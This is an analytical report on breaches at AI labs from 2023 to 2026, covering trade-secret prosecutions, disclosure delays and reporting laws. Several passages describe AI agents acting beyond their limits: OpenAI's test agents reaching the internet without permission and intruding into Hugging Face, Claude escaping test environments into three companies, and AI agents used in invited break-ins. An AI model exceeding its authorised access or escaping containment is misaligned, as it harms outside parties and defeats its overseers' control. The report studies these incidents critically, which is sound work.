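Ding's case became public with unusual fanfare, and the attorney general and the director of the FBI both commented on it. The Justice Department had ended its "China Initiative" in 2022, after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, but promised to keep pursuing Chinese economic espionage in other ways. A Google engineer with a start-up in Beijing was the kind of defendant it wanted. A similar theft to benefit a Texas start-up might have ended in a quiet settlement. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

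The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with a fourteen-count indictment, which sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories and charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each.

At trial the defence argued that Ding was a bad employee but not a criminal. His lawyers said that he had copied the notes to help him remember his own work, that the documents were not really secret, and that he had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them. But the prosecution had plenty of evidence that he had been dishonest. Ding had given MiraclePlus a reference from a Google vice-president he had never met, using an email address that prosecutors said he had created himself. When MiraclePlus asked the "vice-president" for a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. He had also told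 Rongshu's chairman in August 2022 that documents on Google's intranet were confidential, though he believed that what people knew was no longer confidential once they had left the job. This makes it hard to believe he thought he was free to take the files.

The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, after about three hours.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

Both offences require the theft of a trade secret, but they differ in the intent prosecutors must prove. For ordinary theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832), the defendant must have meant to benefit someone other than the owner and known or intended that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage (§ 1831), the defendant must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents. The maximum penalty per count is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine for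 theft, and fifteen years and a $5 million fine for espionage.

Ding's lawyers argued before the trial that the economic espionage charge could not apply because no government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria rejected this argument, ruling that the statute did not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. A thief who acts alone can therefore commit economic espionage if they have the required intent.

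Prosecutors had difficulty connecting Ding's theft to the Chinese state because their evidence of his state ties dated from months after the theft ended. He took the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was dealing with Rongshu, a private company. In the autumn of 2023 he discussed an investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and met officials from a government-backed development zone in Chongqing. Around the start of December he applied to a government talent programme and wrote that he would help China develop "world class compute infrastructure".

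Casey Boome, a prosecutor, argued that a reasonable jury could infer from Ding's later conduct that he had planned to work with state bodies as far back as May 2022. Chhabria thought this "too great a leap". Another argument was that the download of December 2023 was a separate theft, committed when Ding was certainly courting state customers. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen those files and had merely moved them from one place to another. The judge also doubted that prosecutors had ever put this theory to the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

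Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June 2026, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were part of the government, or that Ding had intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, he wrote, Ding had by late 2023 formed a plan to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted by MLex. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

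The argument about timing is persuasive, because a person cannot steal something with an intention formed only afterwards. The remark about making money is more debatable, since a state-owned company that buys a supercomputer presumably benefits from it, and Ding's application to the talent programme explicitly offered to help China. But the remark concerns his intentions in late 2023, so even if Chhabria was wrong about it, prosecutors would still have had no good evidence of his intentions in 2022.

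The Justice Department had announced the verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, a distinction it held for less than seven months. Counting espionage convictions can understate foreign spying on AI labs, because an engineer who steals first and looks for state customers later may never be counted.

### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), which gives the same prison term, puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction,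 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google helped the FBI, and its staff then had to describe their failures in open court, where a competitor or a future thief could learn what its monitoring software detects. Ding was sentenced to less than a year. Other labs will have noticed, and one that discovers a similar theft might reasonably prefer to take back the laptop, accept the resignation and tell nobody.

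On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan and four investment entities with the name Qiji Chuangtan. At least one of these is a MiraclePlus fund. The Treasury's listing for that fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes its property under US jurisdiction and bans almost all transactions with it. China objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

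The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which authorises sanctions on foreigners involved in significant thefts of US trade secrets, so the acquittal on the espionage counts did not prevent this. MiraclePlus is a slightly awkward target, since prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus with a fake reference. But it had invested in a company whose founder was openly offering to replicate Google's platform, and it had repeated his claims about his work at Google in its own publicity.

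## Later breaches at AI companies and how each became public

On 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after sentencing Ding, Judge Chhabria set a trial date for another engineer accused of secretly collecting information at the AI lab where he worked. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors say he hid a recording device in a room where OpenAI executives met, and he has pleaded not guilty, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

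His case is one of seven from 2024 to 2026 that are similar enough to compare with the Google theft and the 2023 OpenAI intrusion. One was a failed attack, and in two cases the company had invited researchers to try to break in.

### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company found its contents encrypted and worked out that someone had installed it around 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's press release.

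OpenAI then used its own AI models to study the device, identified an employee as the person who planted it, and went to the FBI, according to the company's statement in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). It also put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say that on 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. The same day, they say, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, identification and a second recorder like the first. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. The public found out on 13 October, when the Justice Department announced the arrest, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026).

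The detection lag was therefore about two days and the disclosure lag thirteen. The arrest largely determined when the public found out, as it had in Ding's case. A grand jury had indicted Ding only the day before his arrest, according to the Justice Department. Both men were about to fly abroad. Prosecutors say Alfozan had booked himself, his wife and their newborn son one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Had he planned to stay in San Francisco, the FBI might have watched him for longer, which would have lengthened the disclosure lag.

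Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They have not charged him with espionage or trade secret theft, but they allege that he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and that the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets. They also say that a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight after the airline cancelled the first. Alfozan's lawyer says the service member is related to the wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem.

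It is still uncertain whether anything besides conversations left the company. In November, Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reported that prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. A few days earlier, his lawyer had told the court that prosecutors admitted they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over. On 24 November, a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). By 3 December, prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke it, and his lawyer said he had complied with every condition (Focal News, *Prosecutors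 Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

OpenAI found the recorder quickly, after two days behind a television, but office cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. None of the published accounts mentions an alarm at the time. If the allegation about Dropbox is true, OpenAI may have found the copying only because it found the recorder first. Google similarly caught Ding through an investigation that started from something else. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" of Alfozan improperly accessing or removing model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not rule out his having accessed or removed other confidential documents, such as plans or research notes.

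OpenAI also called the FBI this time, which it had not done in 2023. The company may have changed its policy, but the two cases differ too much to be sure. Investigators had far more to work with in 2026, including a named suspect who worked in San Francisco and a physical device that is illegal to plant whatever it records. The criminal complaint called the employer only "Company 1". OpenAI confirmed that it was the company on the day of the announcement, though reporters would presumably have guessed.

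### xAI's suit against a former engineer

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a suspected theft public by going to court. On 28 August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had just left, in federal court in California. Its complaint alleged that on 25 July he had copied confidential files about Grok, xAI's chatbot, from his work laptop to a system of his own. He had sold about $7 million of xAI stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI said that it spotted the copying in August while reviewing its security logs, and that Li admitted in a meeting on 14 August that he had taken files. A judge granted a temporary restraining order against him within days of the filing.

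These dates come from one side of a lawsuit. If they are right, xAI noticed the copying in less than three weeks and made it public less than three weeks later, far faster than Google did with Ding.

xAI had a practical reason to be so open. It wanted the files back and wanted to keep them away from a rival, and it needed a court order for both. A suit like this also works best against a defendant whom the company can name and find, which rules out most hackers. Civil suits are therefore likely to reveal disputes over departing employees much more often than intrusions from outside.

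### Break-ins by invited researchers

Many software companies run bug-bounty programmes, which let outsiders attack their systems under agreed rules and pay them for any flaws they report. In 2026, two security firms used such programmes to get deep into AI labs' systems.

Hacktron researchers working with Anthropic's Claude wrote that on 25 July 2026 they had combined two critical flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, as quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They say they reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the 2023 hacker never reached its code repositories. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*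 (Rao, 2026) notes that the Hacktron effort was part of a bug-hunting programme. The public learned of the breach about eight weeks after it happened, which is unremarkable because security researchers normally wait for a company to fix a flaw before they describe it.

Cathedral, a months-old start-up founded by former members of Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, says its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents went through administrative and sales software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in October 2026. The Washington Post, which had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, published the story on 26 October.

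*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), in Chinese, is the fullest summary of the Post's reporting. According to Cathedral, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they had reached some business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records, but not customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

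Anthropic and Cathedral agree on how the agents got in and roughly on which systems they entered. Anthropic's list of untouched material does not include internal discussions of models, the sort of information the 2023 hacker copied at OpenAI. The companies disagree about how much the break-in matters and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not report everything it had done inside the systems. It adds that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products, which makes "under 12 hours" less alarming. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, points out that nobody independent has settled these disputes and that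 neither side has named the suppliers.

Each company has something to gain from its own version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, has contracts with three federal agencies, and wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading AI developers. Anthropic wants to reassure its customers. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, is probably the most useful source. He reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation and thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that connecting outside software to internal systems is risky for every company, and that Anthropic could have managed it better.

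Anthropic also gave a rare detail about detection. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," a spokesperson told the Post, as quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The spokesperson added that Anthropic had cut off Cathedral's access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. This is better than Google did with Ding. But "some" means that monitoring missed other activity, or at least that Anthropic does not claim to have caught it all. A company can check its alerts against an invited tester's report, but it gets no report from a thief, so it matters a good deal whether the activity Anthropic flagged would have led its staff to the rest.

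The break-in became public only when the Post published its article, at most about four weeks after Cathedral told Anthropic. By then Anthropic had informed federal officials, and Cathedral's report was circulating inside the government, where one unnamed official was alarmed that "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this. Publicity is part of the reward for invited researchers, so the public probably hears about a much larger share of their successful break-ins than of anyone else's.

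### What OpenAI announced of its own accord

On 9 October 2024, three months after the Times story, OpenAI announced that a group with apparent links to China had tried to hack its employees. The group, which OpenAI calls SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user earlier that year and sent staff customer-support emails with malware attached. Opening an attachment would have let the group take screenshots and copy data. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) quotes the company as saying its security team contacted the employees it believed were targeted and found that existing controls had stopped the emails before they arrived.

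Nobody got in, so this was not a security event in the sense used here. Announcing it probably did OpenAI no harm, since the news made its defences look good and appeared in a regular report on how the company fights misuse of its products. It is still useful evidence that attackers with links to China were interested in OpenAI's staff. The executives who dismissed the 2023 hacker as a private individual had less reason to know this. Such reports cover attacks that a company stopped, and might never include one that succeeded.

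The second announcement concerned customer data stolen from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company that OpenAI had used to track how people used the website for its developer product. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported data. It gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published a notice the next day. The data included developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. OpenAI said the attacker had taken no chats, passwords, payment details or access keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

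OpenAI gave notice of the breach 17 days after Mixpanel discovered it, but only one day after receiving the data. It had also notified customers promptly after the ChatGPT bug of March 2023. Silence would have been risky and unkind, because Mixpanel's other clients could have disclosed the breach first and the affected developers might have received convincing scam emails.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

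In one unusual case, an AI lab was the source of the attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected an intrusion into its production systems by an outside party. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and had been taking part in an internal test.

Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman on 10 August, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They concluded from statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face that the intrusion had begun several days before OpenAI became aware of it, and they asked which company had noticed first. They also asked how often in the past year an AI agent inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

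OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and Casar called the answer insufficient. In a second letter, Casar (2026) wrote that the incident was "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested". According to reports that OpenAI and outside investigators had released by then, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued both times. Agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, nearly two months before OpenAI's first public statement.

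These dates make the detection lag hard to define. The automatic alert on 27 June is a kind of detection, but OpenAI learned nothing from it if nobody there understood it. OpenAI made its first public statement 24 days after that alert, but far fewer days after it realised that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

Casar listed several questions that OpenAI had not answered. In its reply, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them, and did not name any law enforcement body or government agency it had told. It also had not explained what happened to the credentials and data the agents took.

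*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, a September press release from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, makes a similar complaint. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known of this by June and cut off the agents' access, and Blumenthal asked why the company had not disclosed it. If the researchers are right, OpenAI left the event undisclosed for at least two months, although their claim reached the Senate second-hand. Both lawmakers also objected to the limits on the outside investigation, but their accounts of those limits differ. Casar wrote that investigators could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that they received data for a single week.

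Casar and Blumenthal both want tighter rules for AI companies, and a damning account of OpenAI helps their case. OpenAI had published much more about this incident than any lab has about a theft of its secrets. By the end of August it had given a technical presentation at a security conference, published its own long account and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of the records. But most of this came after Hugging Face had made it impossible for OpenAI to stay silent. If the agents had entered a company that never noticed, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to tell anyone.

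The Hugging Face news seems to have prompted Anthropic to review its own models' behaviour. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that Claude had entered three companies' systems during tests, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*. The public had not previously heard of these incidents.

### The nine cases side by side

The table lists the two central cases first, then the others by date. It excludes Anthropic's three test incidents because in those the lab's own model got into other companies' systems and the dates of the intrusions are missing.

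| Case | Kind of event | Channel | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | What was taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messaging, early 2023 | Intrusion by an outsider | Press | Under 4 months | About 15 months | Details from employees' forum posts |
| Google and Linwei Ding, 2022–24 | Copying by an insider | Prosecution | 587 days | 68 days | 1,255 documents on AI chips and data centres |
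| SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI, 2024 | Failed attack by an outsider | Company | Not published | Up to 9 months | Nothing |
| xAI and Xuechen Li, 2025 | Alleged copying by an insider | Civil suit | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks | Confidential files about Grok (alleged) |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Intrusion at OpenAI's supplier | Company | Not published | 17 days from the supplier's discovery, 1 day from OpenAI's receipt of the data | Developers' names, emails and browser details |
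| Hugging Face, 2026 | Intrusion by OpenAI's test agents | The victim, then OpenAI | Several days | OpenAI spoke 5 days after the victim and 24 days after its own first alert | Credentials and data |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Invited break-in | Outside researcher | Not published | About 8 weeks from the break-in | Access to staff accounts and a code repository |
| Recording device at OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged bugging by an insider | Prosecution | About 2 days | 13 days | Possibly conversations; alleged copying of files |
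| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Invited break-in | Outside researcher, through the press | Short, for the part Anthropic flagged | About 4 weeks at most | Access to transcripts, pay details and Slack messages |

No channel accounts for more than two of the nine cases. The lab was the first to speak in three of them, each time with a reason beyond informing the public. OpenAI had repelled an attack in one case and had customers to warn in another, and xAI wanted a court order. No lab in the table announced a theft of its own research simply because the theft had happened. A lab could have done so in only three or four cases, so a single such announcement would change this pattern.

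All three cases with an accused insider went to court, and in each the company could name the suspect. The only hostile outsider known to have broken directly into a lab did so at OpenAI in 2023, and that intrusion took by far the longest to become public. Courts are evidently better at making insiders' cases public than outsiders', as one would expect if prosecutors and lawyers need a defendant, though this comparison includes only one intrusion by an outsider. The two invited break-ins suggest that a capable outsider could still get into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The public record contains no hostile equivalent from that year, but that doesn't show whether attackers failed or went unreported.

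OpenAI accounts for six of the nine cases, which is weak evidence that it is less secure than its rivals. It is the best-known AI lab, so attackers, bug-hunters and reporters have more reason to look at it, and it voluntarily disclosed two of the six cases. Google, xAI and Anthropic have one case each. Meta and the Chinese labs have none, though thefts from them may have gone unreported.

None of the nine breaches is known to have involved stolen model weights. Such thefts may really be rare, since labs guard weights more closely than chat messages or office documents. They may also be less likely to become public, because a lab that had lost its weights would have more to hide than any of the companies in the table.

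The disclosure lags appear to shrink over time, from fifteen months for the 2023 intrusion to a few weeks for most of the cases in 2025 and 2026. Labs may have become more open, or more people may be watching them. Part of the apparent decline, however, arises because the table can include a recent breach only if it became public quickly. If a lab discovered an intrusion in October 2026 and kept it quiet for as long as OpenAI did, the public would not hear of it until January 2028.

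## What the law required the companies to report

OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 intrusion, and Google announced nothing about Linwei Ding in the ten weeks before his arrest. Both companies were probably within the law. The absence of a report is evidence that no breach occurred only if somebody had a duty to report one, so the public record is of little use for estimating how often labs have suffered thefts that no rule covers.

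### The rules in 2023 and early 2024

Every American state has a law requiring companies to notify people after a breach of their personal data. Most of these laws start from a short list of sensitive items, such as a person's name together with a Social Security number or a driving licence number. California, where OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, also includes a user name or email address together with the account's password. The laws are meant to let people protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card or changing a password, and they don't cover trade secrets.

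The forum at OpenAI held employees' discussions, presumably with their names attached, but a name on a message is not enough to trigger these laws. OpenAI would have had to notify an employee only if the hacker had copied something like a scan of a driving licence that the employee had posted there.

Some of the 66 files that Ding moved on 2 December 2023 contained information about other Google employees. If that information included any of the listed items, Google had to tell those employees. These laws still did not require Google to tell anyone about the chip designs.

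A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, comes closer to covering stolen research. A listed company that has a cybersecurity incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, which roughly means a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it decides that it is, the company has four business days to publish a description. The rule didn't apply to OpenAI, which was a private company, and it took effect only on 18 December 2023, about eight months after OpenAI's executives told their staff about the hacker.

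Google could not avoid the rule so easily. Its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, and Google's investigators found Ding's main theft on 29 December, eleven days after the rule took effect. The rule covers unauthorised activity on a company's systems that endangers the confidentiality of the information stored there. Ding's copying of 1,255 documents fits that description reasonably well, even though he was an employee.

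The theft may not have been material to Alphabet. The company's revenue in 2023 was more than $300 billion, and an investor might not have cared much about documents held by a man whose start-up had two full-time employees. The public learned of the theft from prosecutors, so Alphabet evidently had not announced it. It may have judged the theft immaterial, or it may have thought that the rule covered only hacking. Materiality depends on the size of the company as well as the value of the secret, so a theft that would ruin a small lab can be immaterial to Alphabet, however useful the files are to a rival.

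No general American law requires a company to tell the FBI that it has been the victim of a crime. A federal offence called misprision of felony punishes people who conceal a serious crime, but courts require an active step to hide it, so silence alone does not qualify. OpenAI's executives were therefore free not to call the FBI in 2023, and Google was under no general duty to report when it called on 5 January 2024.

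### The duty that applied to user data

OpenAI had to consider regulators after a bug showed some ChatGPT users other people's details on 20 March 2023. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires a company to report a breach of personal data to a national authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

*Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that OpenAI notified the Irish authority by that deadline and assumed it would pass the news on. OpenAI also emailed the 440 Italian users whose data the bug might have exposed. But it did not notify Italy's authority, the Garante, which opened its inquiry after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for some weeks.

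The Garante reasoned that because OpenAI had no European office at the time of the bug, the company had to notify the data protection authority of every country whose residents were affected. A company with an office in one EU country can usually deal with that country's authority alone, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, mostly for violations unrelated to the breach. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divides the fine into €9 million for problems with the legal basis for training on personal data, the privacy notice and age checks, €5.68 million for failing to run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered, and €320,000, about 2% of the total, for failing to notify the Garante of the breach. The Garante rated the failure to notify as low in severity because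 the bug had affected few Italians, OpenAI had fixed it quickly, and the company had notified an authority, though it was the wrong one.

OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it made it. The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open, and the case fell under Irish jurisdiction from that date. The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations already complete by then. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities.

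The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it never decided whether the company had broken the duty to notify (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). In principle, that question is now for the Irish authority to decide, which OpenAI had notified on time.

OpenAI's response to the bug helps explain its silence about the messaging intrusion. The managers who kept the intrusion from the FBI reported the bug to a regulator within three days, so the difference was probably due more to the law than to their character. The GDPR defines personal data much more broadly than American state laws do, and an employee's name on a message can qualify. But in early 2023 the GDPR applied to OpenAI through the service it offered to people in Europe, which would not normally cover the internal messages of staff in San Francisco.

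### California's law and the injury condition

California's Senate Bill 53, a reporting law specifically for AI labs, took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

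The definition decides what this is worth. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a theft of model weights counts if it involves "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The remaining kinds of incident are:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of model behaviour
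- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

This definition does not cover research methods or chip designs, and it covers weights only once somebody is hurt. Suppose a spy copies a lab's weights in March and the lab finds out in April. The lab has nothing to report. In November a criminal gang uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft is now a critical safety incident, but the 15 days start only when the lab learns of the death and connects it to its own model. The hospital may never find out which model the gang used. The lab had no duty to warn anyone between April and November, when a warning could have helped.

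The lab's own losses don't make a theft reportable either. A stolen model may have been very expensive to train, but the law doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

Much of this narrowness was deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis written in the last days of the bill's passage, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not list the categories, but the condition that stolen weights must lead to injury fits the description. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted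 further amendments.

This law was in force during the Hugging Face intrusion of summer 2026, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on another company's systems, which most people would call a loss of control. But nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The deception category might apply, since it requires no injury, though OpenAI could dispute whether the agents had deceived it and what that showed about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report, the public could not get a copy, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records act.

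From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents, anonymised and combined. If a summary included no stolen weights, that would mean only that no lab had reported a theft it knew had injured somebody. Any number of thefts could still have occurred that injured nobody, or that injured people the lab didn't know about.

The law puts some indirect pressure on a lab whose weights have been stolen. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they follow that plan. After a theft, a lab's lawyers might want to tone down some of its assurances about security, or they could advise it to say nothing.

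### New York's copy of the definition

New York nearly adopted a broader reporting duty. An earlier version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required labs to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been injured. A lab could have argued that a particular theft created no such risk, but that would have been hard to argue if a foreign intelligence service had a copy of a leading model.

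Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She opened negotiations by proposing a text almost identical to California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and the legislators then bargained some stricter terms back in. The injury condition remained in the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose clause on stolen weights matches California's word for word.

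New York's legislators did win a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it occurred, a fifth of the time California allows. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. New York also exempts the reports from public disclosure, and its yearly summaries start in 2028. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no lab has had to file a report under it yet.

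### Europe's code and the unfinished federal rules

The European Union has the rule most likely to cover stolen weights. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. The Act's rules bind developers whether or not they sign the code.

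Signatories must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadlines as five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach" and two days when a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. According to this summary, the five-day deadline applies even if no one is hurt. The loss of model weights is arguably the most serious breach an AI lab could have, so a signatory would probably have to report it. It is less clear whether a signatory would have to report the loss of research chats or chip designs, because the code's safety chapter covers the risks that models pose to society, and a lab could argue that losing a commercial secret poses no such risk.

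The rule is also very new, and no lab had any such obligation when OpenAI discovered its intruder. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives a timetable under which the AI Office could begin enforcing the Act's rules for new models in August 2026 and for existing models a year later.

A wider US rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), would require companies in essential industries to report serious incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.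 Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Others may report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from disclosure.

CIRCIA could matter more for stolen research than either state law because it isn't limited to incidents involving weights or injuries. But that depends on whether the final rule treats AI labs as critical infrastructure and the quiet copying of files as serious enough to require a report. Many comments on the draft asked CISA to narrow the rule's scope.

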